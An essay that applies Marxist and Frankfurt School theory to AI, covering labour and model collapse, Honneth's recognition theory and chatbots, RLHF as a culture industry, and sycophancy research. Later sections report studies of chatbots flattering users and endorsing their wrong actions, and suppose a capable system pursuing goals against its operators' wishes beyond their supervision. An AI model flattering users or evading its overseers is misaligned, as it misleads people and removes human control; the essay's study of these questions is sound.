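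Tarnoff is right about who paid, but we can't infer from this where the designs came from. According to Daston, military weapons researchers came to organise their calculations much as observatories, railways and insurance companies did, with some people breaking the work into steps for others. An army that mechanises this kind of office is also copying a division of labour. Tarnoff's objection is stronger against the idea that computers exist to discipline workers, which he thinks Pasquinelli comes close to asserting.

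Neural networks are a more serious problem for the theory. Pasquinelli's old principle was that work has to become mechanical before a machine can replace it. But engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody has managed to reduce to steps, such as recognising a face. New Left Review finds his link between the perceptron and the division of labour underdeveloped. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, likewise complains that the book does not show concretely how relations of production drive the development of AI.

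Pasquinelli's partial answer is that the makers of ImageNet, an early and influential collection of labelled pictures, relied on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Those workers had divided the labour of seeing into tiny jobs. But the people who wrote the books and web pages that chatbots learn from had not divided up the task of writing like this. A language model imitates their text, which is different from copying how they organised their work.

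In the lecture he bridges this gap by asserting a "structural isomorphism" (sameness of form) between labour, automation and the commodity. But a year earlier, in his reply to Kohlbry, he had warned against this kind of argument. He wrote that scholars often start a hypothesis from an analogy but don't usually build a thesis on one. By that standard, his claim that AI is the global division of labour in another form is still a hypothesis. The more modest claim that large models' abilities come from the work of a great many people is hard to deny.

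### Can AI improve without fresh human work?

Model collapse does happen, and a small example shows why. Suppose a certain idiom makes up one in every thousand phrases people write, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model generates a thousand phrases, the chance that the idiom never appears is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, a new model that learns only from those phrases will never use it, and nor will any later model that learns from the new one. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work that also finds that collapse cuts off rare cases instead of weakening everything evenly.

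According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when developers train each model only on synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. Developers can instead keep all their human text and add synthetic text to it, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some studies in which the error levels off when real data stay in the mix, and others which conclude that mixing only delays the collapse. The 2026 review also cites a proof that models remain stable if the share of real data is high enough. If stability depends on the share of real data rather than the amount, developers will need more human data as their training sets grow, which favours Pasquinelli's view.

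Other evidence supports him. The experiments in *ForTIFAI* (2025) include some new real data at every generation, on the ground that such data are the main reason to train a new model. Tarnoff reports that OpenAI, Meta and others have signed licensing deals with publishers such as Reuters and the Associated Press, which suggests that good human text is worth paying for. Such text may also become harder to find. *SynthSentry*, an attempt to detect synthetic text in training data, finds that earlier studies of collapse offered no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains any.

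On the other hand, developers now generate training data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a framework from the chip company NVIDIA for producing such data to order. One of the data sets it cites consists of invented Americans whose characteristics match those of the real population, so even generated data isn't free of human material.

Developers can also check synthetic data before they use it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) suggests that models trained on checked data can improve in the near term and converge in the long term instead of degenerating. How good they can get presumably depends on who or what does the checking. A new model may not get far beyond what the people or model judging the data can recognise as good.

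Mathematics and programming are different, because a computer can often check the answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program tests the results, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. DeepMind's AlphaZero had gone further in 2017, learning chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules but no record of human games. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, in settings where a computer can check every step.

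This process still depends on people. DeepSeek's model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and people still choose many of the problems and build the programs that test the answers. No program can test whether a eulogy is good or a housing policy is fair. But once someone has written a test, a model can learn from millions of attempts without further human work. Each improvement can therefore require much less human work, even if it always requires some.

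Pasquinelli went further in the lecture and said that language models were "increasingly struggling" to produce consistent output because of model collapse, and that the social order of AI was already in decline. He gave no measurements, and the leading models have become much more capable in the year since he spoke.

Even if collapse turns out to be unavoidable, it doesn't limit AI in the way his argument requires. It could stop models from improving, but a company whose new model is worse can keep using the old one. And nothing about the mechanism implies that improvement will stop below the human level. The comparison with Marx's formula has a similar weakness. In Marx's theory, a factory without workers would produce no surplus value but would still produce goods, so the limit is on profit rather than on what machines can do.

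### Where an ability comes from and what it can do

Even if Pasquinelli is right that every ability of an AI system comes from collective labour, the system could still surpass the people it learned from. De Prony could not have completed his tables in a lifetime, even with a few able colleagues. His workshop did 63,000 to 80,000 sums a day and finished the tables in under two years, although its workers used only skills that people already had.

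AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more recent case. It learned from structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades, then predicted the structures of almost all known proteins. *Toward AI Realism*, an essay in the left-wing journal *Spectre*, estimates that the same work would have taken all the PhDs in the world hundreds of thousands of years. That can only be a rough guess, but nobody thinks scientists could have done it by hand.

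A defender of the labour theory could fairly answer that de Prony's workshop surpassed each of its members but had no aims of its own and never turned against them. Greater ability is not the same as a conflicting purpose, and the labour theory gives no reason either to expect AI systems to have purposes or to rule it out. Models learn from a record of human work that includes fraud, conquest and strike-breaking as well as cooperation, so their social origin doesn't guarantee that they will be cooperative.

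An AI system's dependence on people would not guarantee that they could control it. Marxists should accept this, because Marx thought that capital could not exist without workers and yet dominated them. He called capital an "automatic subject". If an AI system needed people to build its chips and run its power stations, it would have a reason to keep them working, but no reason to do what they wanted. It might not need new human data for a while, because developers need such data to train models, not to run them. A system already in use could do a great deal of harm before its knowledge went out of date.

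When Pasquinelli denies that AI is autonomous, he means that automation as a whole, over decades, depends on a changing society. This is compatible with the argument about superintelligence, which requires only that a particular system can act against its operators' wishes for long enough to carry out a plan.

Tarnoff does not discuss superintelligence, but his second objection is close to the concerns of alignment researchers. In Babbage's time, factories brought workers together where the employer could see them, but with a large AI model, Tarnoff writes, "not even the master can see inside". Engineers can inspect every number in the model, but they mostly can't explain why those numbers lead to one answer rather than another. Tarnoff thinks attempts to interpret the models yield only partial truths, and he compares these attempts to reading the entrails of sheep.

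Tarnoff also points out that Marxists aren't the only ones who see intelligence as a social product. The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek had a theory of the mind that influenced Rosenblatt. Hayek saw both minds and markets as orders that arise from the interaction of many parts without anyone designing them, and concluded that no planner could understand or direct an economy. So someone can accept that intelligence has a social origin and still expect the result to be beyond anyone's control.

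This is awkward for a theory that describes AI as the eye of the master. Pasquinelli himself observes that on platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, algorithms have replaced the managers before replacing the workers. If Tarnoff is also right, the owners of AI companies are handing supervision to systems that they cannot supervise. As long as the profits keep coming, the owners may not notice that a system has begun to pursue a goal other than profit.

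## What do algorithms and chatbots do to the respect people need from one another?

Axel Honneth starts from what people need from one another, rather than from work as Pasquinelli does. Honneth himself left technology out, but other philosophers have applied his ideas to AI by asking how a system affects the self-worth of the people it sorts or talks to. They make a good case that a biased algorithm can injure people beyond the loss of a job or loan, though nobody has measured the injury. A related argument, that people degrade themselves when they treat chatbots as persons, is weaker than it looks.

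### Love, respect and esteem

Recognising a person, in Honneth's sense, involves both identifying them and making a positive judgement about them, often with an obligation to act on that judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*. A border guard who matches a traveller's face to her passport has only identified her. Honneth's *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992) distinguishes three forms of recognition and matches each to a way of relating to oneself.

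| Form | What other people recognise | What it supports | Typical injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Someone's needs and feelings | Self-confidence | Physical abuse |
| Legal respect | Someone's ability to make responsible decisions | Self-respect | Denial of rights, such as the vote |
| Social esteem | Someone's abilities and contribution to society | Self-esteem | Contempt for a person's work or way of life |

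People can have one of these without the others. A cleaner may have the same legal rights as a surgeon, and know it, yet feel that nobody thinks much of her work. In older societies people received honour along with their rank. Modern societies have split honour into equal respect, which everyone is entitled to, and esteem, which depends on achievement, so people can fail to get it.

Honneth argues that people learn what they are worth from how others see them. A child whose parents answer her cries learns that her needs matter. An adult whom others constantly ignore or demean finds it harder to believe that her own plans are worth pursuing. Honneth therefore regards misrecognition as an injury, not merely as rudeness.

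The injury can also move people to act. Honneth took this idea from the young Hegel, who had rewritten Thomas Hobbes's story about the war of all against all. Hobbes's people fight out of self-interest, but in Hegel's version, someone who attacks another man's property mainly wants to remind the owner that he is a person too, and that the owner ignored him when taking the land. People struggling for recognition can often appeal to a principle their opponents already accept, as women did when they claimed the equal dignity of all "men".

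Feeling slighted doesn't prove misrecognition, since a mediocre painter may be hurt that nobody calls him a genius. And not every injustice begins with disrespect. Nancy Fraser, Honneth's best-known critic on this point, gives the example of a multinational company that moves its factories to raise profits and lays off the workers, though its managers may think highly of them. Honneth argues that economic injustice outrages people because it threatens their sense of who they are. That may explain why the workers are outraged, but not why the company closed the factory.

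### Systems that sort people

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs. The error rate was as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, Waelen and Wieczorek (2022) use Honneth to ask how such errors affect the women concerned. They also discuss programs that repeat stereotypes and products whose designers overlooked women's needs, such as Apple's health software, which long had no way to track menstruation.

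Suppose a hiring program trained on a company's past decisions gives a woman a low score because she spent six years raising children. The plainest failure is one of esteem. Waelen and Wieczorek argue that such a program attaches no value to work that society depends on. They also see a failure of respect, because women who keep meeting the same stereotype may begin to fit their lives to it and so have less say in how they live. A woman who learns that employers' software penalises mothers, for example, may give up her career or decide not to have children.

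Love is the hardest of the three to find in this case. Waelen and Wieczorek argue that stereotypes present women as there to serve others, rather than as people with needs of their own. Honneth mostly had abuse and rape in mind when he wrote about injuries to love, but Waelen and Wieczorek widen the category to include routine neglect of someone's needs. This wider category fits the missing menstruation tracker fairly well. The hiring program fits less well, since nobody expects love from an employer, and the confidence a person gained in childhood will probably survive a bad score.

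When an audit finds that a program has unequal error rates, recognition theory gives several reasons to think that training it on more varied examples until the rates match is not enough. One is that an error rate counts every mistake equally, whatever it means to the person. Waelen (2022), in *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology*, points out that a misspelt name in a passport does not misrecognise anyone. But Google's photo service once labelled a picture of Black users "gorillas", and a single mistake of that kind can damage someone's self-esteem.

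A program can also misrecognise people while working as its designers intended. Waelen imagines a clothes shop whose cameras sort customers into men and women to choose advertisements. A customer who identifies as neither walks in, the system registers a woman, and the shop advertises its discount on dresses. More training data would not help, because the program has no third category. The customer also has no chance to explain, as they would have had with a shop assistant.

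Waelen and Wieczorek favour better data and more women in development teams, but they argue that these measures do not change the social habits that produced the biased data and the male teams. An audit of error rates would not reveal those habits.

A face-recognition program has no opinion of anyone, so it may seem odd to accuse it of disrespect. Waelen argues that it makes sense to call wrong classifications misrecognition if they harm people's self-worth in the way that human contempt does. This test is too broad, because a skin disease can also harm someone's self-worth without misrecognising them. Her paper with Wieczorek gives a better answer, that biased programs pass on attitudes people already hold. Most theorists of recognition accept something similar about institutions. An unjust constitution can disrespect people because it expresses the attitudes of those who wrote it or keep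 it in force.

Whether the harm occurs is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is indirect. Waelen and Wieczorek admit that their claim is strong and call for research to test it. They cite a study in which Instagram lowered users' self-esteem by encouraging them to compare themselves with others, and studies of fitness trackers in which people who missed their targets felt anxious and powerless. These studies don't show harm from a machine mistaking people for something they were not.

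### Is it degrading to treat a chatbot as a person?

Unlike a program that scores job applications, a chatbot appears to respect its users, because it produces sentences like "I'm sorry to hear that". In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that this appearance leads users to offend against their own dignity. They rely on the American philosopher Stephen Darwall rather than Honneth, but both traditions hold that respect between persons is mutual.

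1. To respect someone as a person is to accept that they can make moral claims on you.
2. Such respect has to be mutual. If you accept another's authority over you and have no such authority over them, you submit to them.
3. Chatbots cannot respond to moral reasons, so they cannot return the respect.
4. People who treat a chatbot as a person act as if it had this authority over them.
5. Therefore they lower themselves, and fail in a duty of self-respect.

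Darwall's standard example illustrates the first two premises. If a man is standing on your foot, you can tell him to move. You don't have to persuade him that the world would be better with less pain in it, or hope that he likes you. When you tell him to move, you claim a certain standing for yourself, but you also treat him as someone who can understand a claim and act on it.

Van der Rijt and colleagues base their third premise on the view, dominant when they wrote, that language models have no beliefs or emotions and are far from being persons. They limit the premise to current chatbots. If a later system could respond to moral reasons, the premise would not hold for it, and people might owe it respect.

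They illustrate the danger with the legend that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse, Incitatus, a consul and force the senators to heed its advice. A senator who treated the horse as a colleague would give it authority over himself but could never have authority over it. Chatbots differ from the horse mainly in being much better at seeming to treat people as colleagues in return.

The argument allows some uses of chatbots. Asking for the weather in Oslo is harmless, because it is only a command. Asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable is risky, because the user assumes that the chatbot has the judgement needed to answer. Someone who complains to a company's chatbot wants a refund and also a sincere acknowledgement of the wrong, which the chatbot cannot give. Asking a chatbot for advice on a family quarrel is like asking a cash machine for tips about life. Van der Rijt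 and colleagues consider companion chatbots the worst case, since they exist to imitate affection. They acknowledge evidence that these chatbots can relieve loneliness, but reply that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical way to fail in self-respect.

An obvious objection is that people thank toasters, confide in dogs and grieve for characters in novels, and lose nothing by treating these things as persons. Van der Rijt and colleagues answer that thanking a toaster is plainly a voluntary game. It would be different if somebody insisted that you thank the toaster and sound as if you meant it, or if your hosts expected you to treat their pet as a fellow dinner guest. Chatbots are becoming hard to avoid, they add, and even users who know that chatbots aren't persons may half believe that they are.

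This answer concedes too much. In each humiliating case, a human does the humiliating. Caligula degrades the senators, and he could have done it just as well by making them bow to a hat on a pole. Without the compulsion, the humiliation disappears, even though the toaster still can't return respect. So the lack of reciprocity can't be enough to explain what is wrong.

Half believing in a chatbot is only a factual mistake, so it isn't the wrong that the argument is missing either. Typing "please" to a chatbot doesn't mean accepting its authority, any more than apologising to a shop-window dummy does. A woman who left her husband on a chatbot's advice and against her own judgement might well be servile, but so might one who left him because of a horoscope. The fourth premise wrongly equates ordinary politeness and conversation with obedience.

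The argument works much better for helpdesk chatbots. A passenger who complains about a cancelled train may find that the company has arranged things so that no employee ever hears her. The chatbot's apology doesn't express anyone's regret. This is misrecognition in Honneth's sense, and the company is responsible for it, not the passenger. The helpdesk chatbot, which people have little choice about using, is therefore more troubling than the companion chatbot they chose for themselves. Van der Rijt and colleagues rank the two the other way round.

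Companion chatbots may also fail to give lonely people the recognition they hope for, though there is nothing undignified in enjoying the praise they offer. Hegel imagined a master who enslaves another man and then finds the slave's recognition worthless, because he doesn't regard a slave as an independent judge. A chatbot's praise is open to the same doubt, especially because training on human approval can teach a model to flatter.

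### Praise that keeps people in their place

Sincere praise from real people can also do harm. Honneth himself raised this problem, which he called "ideological recognition". Rutherford (2026), in *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming*, discusses Honneth's examples of the good housewife, whose reputation helps to keep her at home, and the heroic soldier, whose prestige makes other men willing to go to war. The housewife may gain real self-worth from the praise. This is a problem for Honneth because recognition is supposed to make people freer, and here it makes them content with a subordinate role.

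Honneth thinks that such praise works only if it is positive, picks out something distinctive about the people it praises, and is credible to them, which requires using the moral language of their own time. He distinguishes it from genuine recognition by looking for a gap between what the praise promises and what people get. When employers began to describe wage workers as "creative entrepreneurs", for example, they promised them freedom to direct their own careers but gave them insecure employment. A delivery platform that calls its riders their own bosses while an algorithm sets their pay would fail the same test.

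But sometimes there is no gap between what praise promises and what it delivers. The philosopher Amy Allen describes Elizabeth, a five-year-old whose loving parents buy her dolls, send her to ballet and tell her what a sweet little girl she is. She grows up docile, eager to please and generally content. Rutherford thinks Allen exaggerates the material rewards of conventional femininity, but he agrees that Elizabeth received the love and a certain amount of the esteem that her parents' praise promised. Honneth answered that the norms behind her upbringing are out of date and that nobody could reasonably defend them in public any more. Rutherford considers this far too optimistic and mentions the "tradwife" influencers who present traditional gender roles as a rewarding way of life.

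Rutherford attributes the problem to Honneth's neglect of power. In his view, Honneth studies how people treat one another but gives too little weight to the social systems, such as capitalism and patriarchy, that influence what they praise one another for. Rutherford wants critics to ask what function a given kind of recognition serves. He does not claim that recognition only serves the system, because people who want to change a system often appeal to its stated ideals.

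Companion chatbots illustrate Rutherford's point well. Elizabeth's parents might come to doubt the ideals they were passing on to her. But a company that sells a companion chatbot can influence what it praises, and has a commercial reason to prefer whatever keeps customers paying. Someone who studied only the conversations could miss this. Still, praise that serves a commercial purpose isn't necessarily harmful. A physiotherapist's encouragement brings patients back for more paid sessions, but it also helps them walk. To tell harmful praise from helpful praise, a critic still has to ask Honneth's question of whether people end up better able to run their own lives.

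### Loneliness and AI companions

Using AI for company is now common. In the United States, 27 per cent of adult internet users have significant emotional or social uses for AI (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 2026). A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

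About 93 per cent of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, nearly four-fifths of the companion users would still have had such a friendship. Ratings of these AI relationships varied widely between countries. Almost half of the Australians who had AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did. In most countries, a middling rating was the most common.

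Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers stress that this is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both. The survey asked about loneliness and friendship, which are not the same as the self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem in Honneth's theory.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence about causes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time with them. Participants knew how long they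 had to abstain, so some may have reported what they expected to feel, and the p-values are not low enough to rule out chance.

Very little of this can be about artificial friends, because 84.4 per cent of the participants told Zhao and colleagues that they mostly used AI for productivity. Some wrote that during the two weeks they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. This suggests a harm that neither the dignity argument nor the theory of ideological recognition covers. Someone who asks a colleague to check a translation also shows her that he values her French. If he asks a chatbot instead, he doesn't insult her or lower himself, but she loses a small chance to be esteemed.

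### A system that gives people no standing

Suppose a much more capable AI system runs a city's housing, transport and power supply. It houses everyone well and predicts their complaints, but it treats a complaint only as behaviour to be managed, never as a reason to do anything differently. Under many theories of welfare, little would be wrong with this city. A follower of Honneth could say that the residents have lost their standing as people who can make claims on whatever governs them. Writers on superintelligence often treat human disempowerment as an obvious catastrophe, and Honneth's theory helps to explain why it would be bad even for people who remained comfortable.

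Honneth's explanation of indifference is harder to apply to machines. He thinks that infants recognise the people who care for them as persons before they learn to think about the world. In his view, an adult who treats others as objects has forgotten this early recognition, because of reifying habits or an ideology that makes some people out to be less than human. A machine that never had a childhood would not have had this recognition, so forgetting could not explain its indifference.

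His remedy does not apply here either. People who struggle for recognition need opponents who accept some principle they can appeal to, or who at least depend on their cooperation. The residents could protest, but if the system neither accepted such a principle nor needed their cooperation, it would have no reason to give way.

Honneth's theory helps least with the question of where a system's aims come from. In Waelen and Wieczorek's account, the contempt in a biased program comes from people, which gives no reason to expect a program to have aims that no person has. In Hegel's story, each side fights because it wants the other's recognition, but the agent in Bostrom's argument needs no one's recognition and gathers resources because they are useful for almost any goal. That makes it more like the people in Hobbes's story, which Hegel had rewritten. Like the managers who closed the factory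 in Fraser's example, it could ruin people without despising them. Finding out why a system might acquire such goals would require studying how developers train it, which Honneth's theory doesn't cover.

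## Are chatbots trained on human approval a new culture industry?

Developers train chatbots partly by showing people pairs of replies, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people chose. An older part of the Frankfurt School's work is closer to this process than Honneth's theory is. In the 1940s, two of the school's founders studied Hollywood, commercial radio and popular song, which also measured what people liked and sold them more of it. Their theory describes the sameness and flattery of chatbots well. It also holds that the industry creates the wants it satisfies, but there is hardly any evidence yet that chatbots do this.

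### How the culture industry works

In *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Adorno and Horkheimer (1944) argued that films, radio and magazines had become a single uniform system. They objected mainly to how companies made culture and what this did to the audience, rather than to vulgarity. They had nothing against light entertainment as such.

Companies built songs and films from interchangeable parts, such as the hero's brief disgrace or the spoilt heiress who meets her match. Viewers could tell from a film's opening who would end up rewarded or punished. Someone who heard the first notes of a hit could guess the rest and feel flattered to be right. Adorno and Horkheimer called this standardisation and gave it a commercial explanation, that film-makers distrusted any script without a bestseller behind it because anything untried was a risk. They argued that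 standardisation came from how a particular economy used technology. They disagreed with the industry's defenders, who blamed the technology itself on the grounds that a few studios serving millions of people had to make identical goods.

A company that sells the same thing again and again has to make it look different. Adorno called this pseudo-individualisation, meaning small variations that pass for choice. For example, he and Horkheimer considered the difference between Chrysler's and General Motors' cars basically illusory, like the difference between Warner Brothers' and MGM's films. Companies also graded their products. "Something is provided for all so that none may escape," Adorno and Horkheimer wrote. Companies made A films and B films, and their researchers sorted the public by income into red, green and blue areas on a chart.

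Studio heads answered such criticism by citing ticket sales as the public's vote for their films. Adorno and Horkheimer agreed that people wanted these films, but argued that they had learned what to want from earlier ones, so the industry was obeying a vote "which it has itself inspired". They called this a circle of manipulation and "retroactive need". If they were right, public approval cannot justify the product, however widespread it is.

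In 1938 Adorno joined the Princeton Radio Research Project, where listeners pressed a button to show whether they liked a song. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, an essay on this period, recounts that he refused to treat their reactions as the starting point, because he thought society had conditioned them in advance. As support, he cited fan mail to an educational station in the Midwest that broadcast classical music. The letters all took much the same form, repeated the announcer's language and mentioned nothing in the music. He compared their writers to a radio fan who walks into a bakery and asks for bread in the words of the advertisement. The letters are weak evidence, since people who write to thank an announcer may echo him out of politeness. But his suspicion that people's recorded preferences may partly reflect what they are used to also applies to chatbots and any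 other system trained on human approval.

### Generative AI as the industry's ideal tool

Many critics dismiss generative AI because it only recombines existing work. In *AI and The Culture Industry* (2024), Tomasz Konicz agrees that it can produce nothing new, but argues that this makes it the perfect tool for an industry that wants endless variation without novelty. He describes an artist at a ten-person company that makes mobile games. Designing a character used to take weeks, but takes two or three days with an image generator. The artist, who had enjoyed making things, now corrects what the software produces.

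Konicz expects the change to spread from small companies to Hollywood, where the producer Tyler Perry suspended an $800 million studio expansion after seeing what OpenAI's video generator could do. Konicz thinks people will eventually come home from work to a film or game generated just for them from the data they leave online. This would be the most extreme form of pseudo-individualisation if those works differed only in their details.

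Konicz's boldest claim is that machine-made culture will be free of subversion. Human employees leave traces of their own lives in what they make, so a critic can look at the monsters in a horror game and ask what working conditions produced them. In a generated game, he writes, there is nothing left to decipher. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, which insists that companies built these systems out of billions of human works, with the help of badly paid people who labelled them. A model that learned from those works also learned from the traces in them. He also can no longer say that AI produces nothing new, given the theorems it has proved. His economic argument still holds, because it requires only that studios use AI to produce variations.

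Bruschi and Medeiros (2024) conclude in *A obra de arte na era de sua repetitividade algorítmica* that the creative industry is as easy to automate as any other mechanical work because it was already repetitive. This resembles Pasquinelli's principle that work becomes mechanical before a machine takes it over.

Konicz attributes the sameness to the data that AI systems learn from. He doesn't discuss the later stage of training in which people choose between replies, although that stage most resembles Adorno's button.

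### How approval becomes a reward

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has learned to predict a vast amount of text, then take three steps.

1. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply y a score r(y) that predicts these choices. The usual assumption is P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and the chance rises with the gap.
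3. Developers tune the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from the original model. They maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones.

The best possible solution to the third step has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives reply y, and π(y) is its probability after tuning. The smaller β is, the more the score counts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work that treats this as a form of Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior.

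Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.4055/0.1), or about 58. If the two replies were equally likely at first, A's share rises from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share after tuning, β = 1 | A's share after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
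| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the chatbot would reproduce the raters' division of opinion exactly. With β at 0.1, it would almost always produce what a modest majority prefers. A film studio with an audience split the same way could make six films of one kind and four of the other, but the tuned chatbot would almost never produce what the 40 per cent prefer. In this respect RLHF can standardise more thoroughly than Hollywood did.

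*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a result of this kind for two outcomes and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". The penalty in the third step keeps the chatbot close to the original model and keeps its replies varied, and a single number, β, controls both effects. The paper suggests separating them, so that developers can ask for more variety without changing the rest. Learning from approval therefore doesn't have to produce such uniformity. Adorno and Horkheimer could cite this as support, since they held that standardisation came from what companies wanted from a technology. But the formula describes perfect training, which real developers only approximate, so it doesn't show how uniform actual chatbots are.

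### Do raters prefer what is typical?

The example assumed that the original model produced every reply equally often. In practice some replies are much more common than others, and raters may like them for that reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call such a preference typicality bias. They tested for it in a public collection of ratings, using 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. They measured how typical each reply was by the probability that two large models, before any such tuning, assigned to its wording. The more typical replies tended to get higher marks for helpfulness.

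They express this by writing the reward as true quality plus α times the log-probability of the reply under the original model. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the model, with a margin of 0.07. When α is above zero, tuning raises the original probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Take two equally good jokes, one of which the original model tells 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ is 6. The ratio of 1.5 to 1 becomes 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and the commoner joke's share rises to 92 per cent, even though nobody thinks it is funnier. (This is only an illustration. The estimates of α come from average probabilities per word or word fragment, so they don't go straight into a formula about whole replies.)

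Among equally correct replies, those in ordinary wording are often clearer, so some of what Zhang and colleagues count as bias may be a sensible liking for clarity. They point to general findings in psychology, for example that people prefer what they have met before and what takes little effort to understand. Adorno's flattered listener, who guesses how the tune goes on, has the same preference, but Adorno would have blamed the music business for it. Both explanations could be right, since a liking for the familiar may be universal while companies influence what becomes familiar.

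Testing for "retroactive need" would require following people for months to see whether reading chatbot prose makes them rate such prose more highly. The closest evidence concerns what people write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites one study in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot-like model produced less varied content. These writers were using AI at the time, so the studies don't show that their tastes had changed.

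### Different brands, similar answers

The competing AI companies are the closest counterparts here to Chrysler and General Motors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and reported in detail on 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that any two answers could be scored for similarity, with 1 meaning the same. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8.

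Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both began a sentence with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models seemed to offer only two ideas, that time is a river or, less often, a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, find much of this evidence weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas have nothing in common, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. In the original data, answers to the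 same request passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains.

They also corrected the example about time. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river and 13.6 per cent to a weaver. In a set of answers from the original project, the shares were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent. One idea dominated, with many rare ones around it. One dominant cliché supports the culture industry thesis at least as well as two would. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and nobody gave the same request to a comparable group of people. The river is a very old metaphor, and most people might have chosen it too.

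None of this shows that human approval caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues left the causes open, and models from different companies also learn from overlapping text. Studies that compare models before and after tuning provide stronger evidence. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several in which RLHF substantially reduced variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models tuned on example replies, without comparisons between replies, can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, so the preferences used in RLHF do seem to matter.

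### Flattery

Raters may also prefer replies that praise them. Researchers call the result sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users or flatters them more than it should. They used to measure it by plain errors, such as agreeing with a user who thinks Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how models approve of what users have done, which is harder to check. They published an expanded version in the journal *Science* in March 2026.

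Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models of the time. In the later version of their paper, they report that human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of general requests for advice, and that the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked only posts where the forum had judged against the writer, so the human figure is zero by design, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases, which is still a lot. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, called the intention to clean up "commendable".

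In an experiment on the effects of flattery, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the chatbot again for such questions.

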